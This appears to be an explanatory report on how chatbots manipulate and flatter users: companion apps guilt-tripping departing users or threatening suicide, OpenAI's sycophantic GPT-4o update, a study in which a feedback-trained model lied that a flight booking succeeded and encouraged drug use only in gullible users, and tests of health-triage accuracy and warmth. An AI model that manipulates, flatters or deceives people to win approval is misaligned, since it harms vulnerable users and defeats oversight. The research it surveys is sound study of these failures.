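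The third group violates the user's boundaries through jealousy, unwanted sexual advances or manufactured arguments. A Character.AI companion told a user not to wear a certain dress to a party, and threatened suicide when she tried to break up with it. She knew the companion wasn't real, but the experience frightened her enough that she is wary of trying another such relationship. Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Karpas that nearly all users know they are talking to a chatbot, but that knowing this does not change how the brain responds.

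The clearest link to money comes from a user of an app called BIMOBIMO. When she argued with her companion, he would angrily block her, and she had to win him back. A quarrel quickly used up the day's free messages, and she then had to pay to continue making up, at the point when she least wanted to stop.

This is one person's account, and a daily limit has an ordinary purpose, which is to contain computing costs. It also interrupts happy conversations. The limit becomes a problem when combined with a character that starts fights, and nothing in the interview shows that BIMOBIMO planned the combination. Chen and Hiniker point to a precedent in online dating, where notices that "someone likes you" led people to return to an app or buy a subscription. Match Group, which used such notices, came under a permanent FTC order that restricts deceptive advertising.

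The study had only sixteen participants, so it can't show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited some of them because they had posted about their relationships, and participants chose which excerpts to share. The study does add cases in which a companion resisted a user's real attempt to leave. One woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but a farewell conversation with her companion made her doubt the decision.

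### Whether anyone intended it

Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, list 37 dark patterns that could occur in chatbots and sort them into five groups:

- exploiting data and memory, for instance by making an account hard to delete
- misleading users, as when a chatbot claims to be a therapist
- prolonging use beyond what the user intended
- creating a false emotional connection, for instance by simulating vulnerability
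- coercive selling, through teasers, pressure or hidden advertising

The manipulative goodbyes fall mostly into the third and fourth groups, and the BIMOBIMO quarrels relate to the last. Joshi and her co-authors built the list by collecting dark patterns from research on older technologies and asking which ones could carry over, so it is a guide to what to look for and doesn't measure how often each pattern occurs. They recommend natural breaks in conversation, easy exits, and simulated emotion only for users who opt in. They also advise operators not to use attachment to drive purchases.

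Joshi and colleagues count a pattern as dark whether or not anyone intended it, because a language model can produce manipulative text that no designer asked for. That rule is sensible for protecting users, but it does not establish whether the pursuit of revenue caused the messages.

De Freitas has at times written and spoken as if the manipulation were deliberate. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), he called it "a new engagement tactic", which suggests that somebody chose to use it. He and his colleagues are more careful in the paper's closing pages. They leave open whether the behaviour comes from training, comes from developers' instructions or emerged unplanned, and whether designers know how common it is.

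The researchers' main evidence for a commercial motive is Flourish, a public benefit corporation (a company with a declared social purpose) and the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras at the time. None of its 200 replies was manipulative, which shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressure. But Flourish, unlike the others, is a wellness product with a single supportive character, and that alone might explain the difference. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and users create many of the characters on such apps. If users like brooding, possessive boyfriends, those characters will also be brooding and possessive when users say goodbye. The companion that threatened suicide was a user's version of a mentally ill character from a novel.

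Language models are also trained on a lot of fiction in which lovers beg each other to stay. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a ChatGPT companion that said it was worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved. ChatGPT is a general assistant, so a business model built on companionship is unlikely to be the only reason chatbots produce such messages.

The commercial aim of keeping users engaged could produce such messages without anyone writing them. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that the chatbot company Chai tested on its own customers. The chatbot drafted several replies, and a second model, trained on millions of past replies, picked the one it scored as most engaging. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back. Conversations became up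 to 70% longer, and over 30% more users came back.

That rule counts a polite goodbye as a failure because the user leaves, but rewards a cliffhanger that gets the user to reply "what is it?" A model trained this way could learn to discourage users from leaving, and the cause would still be commercial, since the company chose the goal. Chai's researchers openly defended the goal, arguing that a chatbot of this kind exists to entertain and that people who find it captivating will talk to it for longer.

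But the audit gives this suspicion little support. Chai had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five apps, although it may have changed its system in the intervening two years. The mix of tactics is also odd for a deliberate commercial strategy. A company carefully tuning its goodbyes for profit should have used fear of missing out, which kept users longest with no measurable downside, more than emotional neglect, which kept them least and annoyed them badly. Yet fear of missing out made up only 16% of the manipulative replies, while emotional neglect made up 21%.

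There is good evidence that these messages exist and prolong conversations, but only weak evidence that anyone designed them to make money. The rates range from 0% to 59%, which suggests that operators' choices make a large difference even when a model writes the words. An operator that knows about the messages and leaves them in place is accepting whatever engagement they bring. To show more than that, an investigator would need the companies' own tests of how different replies affect conversation length and retention. Chai was running such tests by 2023, so some of those records probably exist for at least one of the five apps.

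## The flattering version of GPT-4o and training on user approval

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default language model at the time. Users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when a user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it had potential. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what went wrong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Together, these sources describe internal tests and decisions, information that is missing for most companion apps.

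### What OpenAI changed and which warnings it overruled

OpenAI's first account, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's flattery to too much weight on short-term feedback. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how short-term feedback came to have so much weight.

OpenAI's engineers usually test many small changes to a model separately and then combine them into one update. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, more recent data and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies as a new training signal. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.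 Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as safety tests, mainly for malicious use. The results of the automated tests were generally good, as were those of an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new model and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of other users. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although its published rules for its models discouraged it. Its competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

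Some employees who tried the model by hand warned OpenAI that it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the A/B test liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning about a version known internally as HH. Engineers had narrowed many candidates down to a handful, and HH did best in the A/B test. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to return daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going, and three employees said that the team set up a discussion channel about the problem. OpenAI says that sycophancy was not explicitly flagged in its hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but the employees' account makes the decision to release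 HH harder to excuse.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI called the version it restored, from late March, more balanced, but that version was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. The withdrawal therefore removed the worst of the flattery but not all of it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because ChatGPT would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding.

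### How approval ratings become behaviour

In the reinforcement learning stage of training, a model writes several replies to a prompt, and the developer computes a reward for each, usually by combining signals such as whether the reply is correct, safe and popular with users. The training program then adjusts the model slightly to make replies with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely. It repeats this process over a great many prompts.

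An example with invented numbers shows how ratings can lead this process astray. A man asks whether he should put $10,000 of savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid reply advises him to see the accounts first and explains how restaurants fail, while a flattering one praises his loyalty and courage. The main signal, which measures the quality of the advice, gives the candid reply 0.80 and the flattering one 0.50. Among users who press a rating button, 55% approve of the candid reply and 90% of the flattering one. If *w* is the weight on approval, then

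reward = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval

Suppose also that 20% of those who get the candid reply invest, compared with 60% of those who get the flattering one, and that investors lose $4,000 on average.

| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with no weight on approval | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Reward with a weight of 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Reward with a weight of 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
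| Average loss per user | $800 | $2,400 |

The flattering reply scores higher once the weight on approval passes about 0.46. Two changes that each raise the weight by 0.25 would therefore pass a test separately but fail together, which is how OpenAI describes its own update. The new signal can have this effect just by reducing the old one's share of the total, even if the old one remains as accurate as before.

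Flattery can become a model's usual response even if it scores only slightly better than the alternative, because training rewards it again in every round. If the model starts out flattering people 20% of the time and each round raises the odds of a flattering reply by 10%, it flatters them 63% of the time after 20 rounds and 92% after 40.

Users rate a chatbot's answer within seconds, so the training reward doesn't reflect money they lose later by following its advice, for example when a restaurant it encouraged them to open closes after a year. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but that would help only where users eventually find out that the advice was bad.

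### Manipulating only the users who respond to it

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested how far such training could go. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, on ratings from language models simulating users.

In one setting, a user asked the model to book a flight, and the booking tool failed out of the user's sight. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, users said they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and rated encouragement highly. The original model almost never encouraged them, but after a few rounds of training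 it did, sometimes with practical advice.

Most real people would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging their drug use, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users who would. Background notes suggested that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This earns the highest possible reward because each group gets replies it rates well. As long as the model can distinguish the groups, the majority's good judgement does not protect the susceptible users. The model could distinguish them even when the notes did not call the susceptible users gullible.

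Standard tests can miss such a model. With 2% of users susceptible, it scored no worse on tests for sycophancy and toxic language than before training, because those tests do not imitate susceptible users. Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Making safety examples up to three-quarters of the training data barely reduced the harmful replies, though it improved the test scores. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the trained model replaced the lie with subtler attempts to talk users out of travelling.

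The experiment used only simulated users, and the researchers made some of them reward harmful replies. It therefore shows what training does when such users exist, but not how common they are. It also does not show that ChatGPT targeted anyone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Some families have sued OpenAI. These cases could occur even if the model flattered everyone equally, because flattery does the most damage to people who are already losing touch with reality.

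### What flattery does to ordinary users

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found evidence that flattery also affects people who are not especially vulnerable. They first put personal questions to 11 models of the GPT-4o generation and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of questions was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. The forum's users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post chosen, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

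Three experiments with 2,405 participants then measured the effects. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. After eight exchanges, those whose actions were endorsed rated themselves 25% more in the right (1.04 points on a seven-point scale) and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising (0.49 points). The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people only imagined the quarrel. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants whose actions the model had disapproved of apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose actions it had endorsed.

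People nevertheless preferred the endorsing model. They rated its replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted it 6 to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some participants called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. In one experiment, the researchers told some people that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. People trusted the advice less when told it came from an AI, but its flattery influenced their judgement just as much.

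Cheng and colleagues conclude that the feature that causes harm also drives engagement. Their evidence for harm is stronger than their evidence for engagement, because they asked people whether they would return but did not observe whether they did. The study also had no neutral chatbot, so part of the gap may come from the disapproving model pushing people to apologise. In the real quarrels, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have owed no apology.

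Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reported a less troubling result. They gave 1,500 people decisions from a pool of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided with or without first talking to a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet the conversations moved people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even slanted advice contains information, and that people who expect some flattery discount it.

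They also tested a chatbot told to be even more sycophantic. People found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that fewer wanted to use it again. Cheng and colleagues' result seems to contradict this, but they compared endorsement with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared some flattery with a lot. Both results make sense if people like moderate flattery but dislike heavy flattery. An operator that followed its users' tastes would then make its chatbot much less flattering than HH, though probably still more flattering than is best for users in a quarrel.

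### Heavy use and emotional dependence

In March 2025, a month before the update, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a trial they had run the previous autumn on how ChatGPT affects its users. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. At the end they measured loneliness, time with other people, compulsive use and emotional dependence, meaning a felt need for the chatbot and distress at being without it.

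People spent the most time with the engaging voice, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. But among people who used ChatGPT for equally long, both voice groups were slightly less dependent and less lonely than the text group. That comparison may make the engaging voice look better than it is, because if the voice creates dependence by getting people to talk for longer, holding time constant removes that effect.

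People who spent the most time with ChatGPT were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on it. The researchers had not assigned anyone to heavy use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as resulted from it. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain either change. Dependence was low in most participants, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

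A companion study analysed more than 4 million ChatGPT conversations from 4,076 people and surveyed those people about how the conversations had made them feel, according to Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average, which surprised the researchers.

When OpenAI chose a version of GPT-4o partly because people came back to it more often, it already had reason to doubt that more use was good for them, though this evidence does not prove that more use harms people. OpenAI has acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process.

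### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. According to a note in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of sycophancy in 106 models, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 describes a training signal aimed specifically at sycophancy. The training signal appears to have worked, at least against open flattery. A study by Kirgis and colleagues scored the intensity of praise in long simulated conversations, and ChatGPT's average fell from 1.66 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with GPT-5.

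Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite those figures and add newer ones. They collected 57,000 replies from ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to quarrels from the same Reddit forum. They sent each prompt through the website that consumers use and through the programming interface, which developers use and most researchers test. The websites were generally more sycophantic. In the most extreme case, the odds of a sycophantic reply were 7.56 times as high, which would raise a rate of 50% to 88%. Operators often instruct their consumer products to sound warm and supportive, which may explain the gap.

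One of the tests presents the same quarrel from each side in turn and counts how often a model tells both people that they are not at fault. DeepSeek did so in 43% of cases on its website and 82% through the programming interface, although models usually flatter users more on the website. Klem and Peters also cite a review in which 96% of 113 studies had relied mainly on the programming interface, so published figures may often understate the flattery that consumers meet.

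Anthropic found that its own chatbot, Claude, was sycophantic in 9% of real conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company was grading its own product with an automatic classifier, so the figures are not comparable with those of Klem and Peters. Still, Claude was more sycophantic than its average about relationships, where Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made people less willing to reconcile.

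Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages of their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the chatbot in the main experiment, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. Competition for users does not seem to be making chatbots more flattering over time, but it has not made them impartial.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

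OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, and some users protested that they had lost a friend. Within days Altman restored the old model for paying subscribers, writing on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Attachment had become a reason to subscribe, as it had with Replika's romantic features.

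On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models now let users choose a friendlier style and adjust the warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If the percentage refers to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025, the number would be up to 800,000. The share understates demand, because most users were on the free service and could not choose GPT-4o.

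Those who did choose it fought to keep it, sending thousands of messages about GPT-4o during a live podcast with Altman. One user wrote that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. Some tried to build replacements at home through the programming interface. GPT-4o remained available there after it left ChatGPT on 13 February, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that isolated people could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, and that some of those who lost one might grieve as they would for a friend.

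These users make it harder to say that GPT-4o was simply harmful and that OpenAI was right to remove it. They knew of its reputation, had newer models available and still preferred it. Their preference does not show that the model was good for them, since Cheng and colleagues found that people also prefer advice that makes them worse at ending a quarrel. But some of them were losing real support, and OpenAI had encouraged their attachment by making ChatGPT warmer over several years.

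### Pursuit of engagement or an honest mistake

No account from OpenAI or its employees describes anyone asking for a flattering chatbot. A thumbs-up is an obvious measure of a good answer, and OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually does mean something went wrong. The company dropped HH within days, despite the public embarrassment, and later trained its models against sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues also found sycophancy in models that anyone can download and run, whose makers may earn nothing from longer conversations. Training on human approval can evidently produce flattery even when the developer has no plan to keep people hooked.

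The evidence that engagement played a part comes from how OpenAI chose HH. By April 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure inside the company, and HH did well on it. Thumbs-up ratings had helped make the model flattering during training, and the return rate then helped HH get chosen over less flattering candidates. There is therefore better evidence that a commercial motive caused the release than that it caused the flattery.

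OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the reporters that the company watches whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Return visits are a reasonable measure of most of what ChatGPT does, since people stop using a tool that writes broken code, but they are a poor measure of personal advice if people are more eager to return to a chatbot that wrongly takes their side.

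The two explanations are therefore compatible. OpenAI probably believed that approval and return visits showed it was helping people, but the belief was also profitable, which gave the company less reason to test it. Some of its staff had seen the danger early. OpenAI's technology had powered Replika until the two companies parted, and in 2020 OpenAI employees argued over whether that was safe. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

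OpenAI's actions after May 2025 are better evidence of its priorities, because by then it knew that training on user ratings could make a model flattering. It released a less flattering model and eventually retired GPT-4o despite protests from paying customers. Neither decision fits a company that puts engagement above everything else. But in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals that included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

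## Health advice from chatbots, and whether a warmer manner makes it less accurate

Accuracy is easier to study in health advice than in personal advice, which often has no agreed right answer, because doctors can settle the right answer to a health question before anyone asks a chatbot. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that one in six American adults consults a chatbot about health at least once a month, and reports an experiment that tested whether such consultations help.

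### What happened when the public asked for help

Between August and October 2024, the researchers gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios and asked them to respond as though they were at home with the problem. In one, a student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four others had listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

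The researchers assigned people at random to four groups. Three groups used chatbots, one running on GPT-4o, one on Meta's Llama 3 and one on Command R+, which searches the web. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers.

The models did well at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the full scenario, but less well at choosing what to do. They named relevant conditions much less often when a participant had to describe the problem.

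| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right action, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants' own final answers were even worse. In every chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% chose the right action. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that a little under half of its answers included one. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

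The conversations went wrong in two ways. First, users often left out important symptoms. Of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and only seven of those 16 users mentioned further symptoms later. Second, even when the chatbot named a relevant condition, about half of the users did not include one in their answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions users then listed, 38.7% were relevant, so users chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

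UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary on the study, points out that doctors train for years to draw out what a patient has not thought to mention. The chatbots left much of that work to the user. They also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

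None of the participants was ill. A person with a real headache knows more about it than a scenario can convey and has more reason to keep asking questions, but may also be too frightened to think clearly. The models are now more than two years old. Newer ones score higher on medical exams, but exam scores were a poor guide to how well people did when using a model. In several cases a model scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions about the conditions in a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

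### ChatGPT Health and the models of 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users in the United States connect their medical records. *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (Digital Health, 2026) reports, citing OpenAI, that about 40 million American adults use ChatGPT Health for health advice each day. That figure probably covers all of ChatGPT, because only a small group of early users had ChatGPT Health in February, according to *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds* (Pye, 2026).

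Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, published the first independent evaluation of ChatGPT Health that month. They wrote 16 versions of each of 60 cases and compared the chatbot's 960 answers with the urgency that three physicians had assigned. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was too slow in 52% of emergencies and too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' article *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Playing down the symptoms in the message multiplied the odds of a shift towards less urgent advice by 11.7, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026).

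The widely reported 52% figure rests on very few cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) found that only four of the 60 cases in the released data counted as unambiguous emergencies. Two described an asthma attack and two diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The 16 versions of each case gave 64 answers, of which 33 (52%) were not urgent enough. Asthma accounted for 28 of those 33, and a physician who reviewed answers for the new study doubted that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department at once.

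The original test also required the chatbot to answer with one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the same cases in different formats on six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Test on the four emergency cases | Answers that were not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, all 16 versions of each case | 51.6% |
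| ChatGPT Health, basic version of each case | 25% (1 of 4) |
| Six general models, original prompt | 16.7% |
| Six general models, patient's own style, answer in prose | 50.0% |
| Six general models, patient's own style, answer as one letter | 20.8% |

Every prose answer that counted as a failure told the patient to seek care the same day, which the scoring placed one level below going to the emergency department at once. Many added a condition, such as going to the emergency department if a ketone test came back high. The researchers scored only the main recommendation, so a sensible conditional plan could count as a failure. The models may also have actually given less urgent advice in prose, since each format produced a fresh answer. Either way, the failure rate varied between 17% and 50% depending on the format, so it can't be quoted as a fact about chatbots in general.

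Across all 60 basic cases, the six models gave an acceptable answer 81.8% of the time with the original prompt, compared with 80.0% for OpenAI's ChatGPT Health. ChatGPT Health was about as accurate on this test as general assistants of the same period. Both gave the wrong urgency in roughly one case in five, by the original study's standard.

Newer models have since replaced those six, and nothing here shows how well real people do with any of them. It is somewhat encouraging that 37% of the prose answers included at least one question for the patient, a partial step towards the interviewing that was missing in 2024. But the test ended before the patient could reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say the most important experiment missing from the field is one in which the model gets answers to its questions.

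### The benefit to people without a doctor

People who can see a doctor the same day should probably do so. Many can't, because of cost, distance or a waiting list, and for them a chatbot should be compared with a search engine or with doing nothing. In the British experiment in 2024, chatbot users chose the right action as often as the control group, who searched or relied on what they knew, so the chatbots had no measurable effect on that decision.

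That experiment covered only a first decision about new symptoms. The family physicians' article lists other uses, such as summarising test results and preparing questions for an appointment, where the user already has a diagnosis or will soon see someone who can correct a mistake. Chatbots may well be more useful for these tasks. A person who would otherwise have ignored a symptom also gains from any answer that sends them to a clinic, but a study that gives everyone a task to complete can't measure this benefit.

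Error rates also appear to be falling. GPT-4o chose the right action in 64.7% of the British scenarios when it was given all the facts, while the 2026 models did so in about 82% of the New York cases. Part of that gain may come from an easier test, since the New York cases had four options instead of five, and 24 of the 60 accepted either of two answers. The diabetic emergencies allow a fairer comparison. ChatGPT Health gave insufficiently urgent advice in five of 32 answers about them. With the original prompt, the six general models did so in none of 24, though they were given only the basic versions.

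### Why users miss a confident mistake

A language model writes equally fluent sentences whether or not they are true, so its wording doesn't reveal uncertainty the way a doctor's voice often does. Asking the model how sure it is helps very little. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports a test in which chatbots rated their confidence in each answer. They gave a high rating 95.6% of the time, including in all 23 cases where they had underestimated an emergency.

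Reading the explanation is a better check, but it takes some medical knowledge. Digital Health Insights describes a case in which ChatGPT Health correctly set out the signs of early respiratory failure and then advised the patient to wait. A worried parent who skips to the recommendation might miss the contradiction that a nurse would notice.

Users also see only one answer. The two people who described bleeding around the brain got opposite advice, and neither could have known that a slightly different message would have changed it. Bean and colleagues found that some participants trusted a chatbot as they would a person, one because "the AI seemed pretty confident". A more careful participant held back a piece of information, then used it to test the conditions the chatbot suggested.

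Experience doesn't reliably correct misplaced trust either. Most minor illnesses get better whatever people do, so a user whose chatbot wrongly dismisses a symptom will usually recover and conclude that the advice was good.

### Training a model to be warmer

Few of these errors have an obvious commercial cause. Anyone can download Llama 3 and run it without paying Meta, and the people who used it did about as badly as those who used GPT-4o. A chatbot run by a charity would also give poor advice to patients who left out a symptom. Commercial pressure could make advice more cautious, since an operator has more to fear from a missed heart attack than from an unnecessary trip to hospital. Bean and colleagues raise that possibility but found no significant sign of it in their participants' choices.

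Warmth is a more plausible commercial source of error. Operators give chatbots a friendly manner because people like it and come back. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether that manner makes chatbots less accurate and more sycophantic. They took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had made public, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style while keeping its meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, on the new replies. Fine-tuning adjusts a model so that it is more likely to write like the examples.

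The researchers compared each warm model with its original on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical exam questions. The originals were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the test. The warm versions had error rates 7.43 percentage points higher on average, and 8.6 points higher on the medical questions. The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which can only describe particular models or conditions, because the average rise was below 10 on all four tests. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's summary for the public, reports that most models reject the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, while a warm one called coughing "an interesting response".

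The gap generally grew when the message contained something personal. If the user mentioned feeling sad, the warm models made 11.9 points more errors than the originals, but if the user admired the chatbot, the gap shrank to 5.24 points. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", and 12.1 when the user also added an emotional remark. People who ask about their health are often upset and often have a theory about what is wrong, so their messages are likely to bring out these errors.

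These models were not rewarded for agreeing with users, which can happen when a model is trained on user ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the link between warmth and inaccuracy comes from human writing, in which people tend to soften bad news and avoid contradiction when they are being kind. A model that learns to write warmly may learn these habits too.

The researchers checked whether the extra errors came from some effect of fine-tuning other than warmth. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but after allowing for length, their error rates were still 6.99 points higher. In the most important check, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations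 rewritten in a cold, blunt style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, which suggests that retraining alone did not cause the warm models' extra errors.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the first version of the paper, compared warm and cold versions of only two models. The published version added GPT-4o, and the share of comparisons in which the cold model made significantly fewer errors than the warm one fell from about 90% to 79%. The published title is also more cautious, using "can" instead of "makes".

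### Whether warmth was to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that much of the loss of accuracy comes from retraining a model on old chat logs, whatever their tone. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same kind of public source and trained three small models in two main ways, on the original replies and on warm rewrites of them. If warmth caused the loss, only training on the warm rewrites should make the models less accurate. The table gives the percentage of medical exam questions that each model answered correctly.

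| Model | Before training | After training on the original replies | After training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 58% | 59% |

Retraining lowered scores by 2 to 10 points, and warmth changed them by only one point in either direction. On general knowledge, the warm versions of Llama and Qwen scored four points lower than the neutral ones, but the warm version of DeepSeek scored nine points higher.

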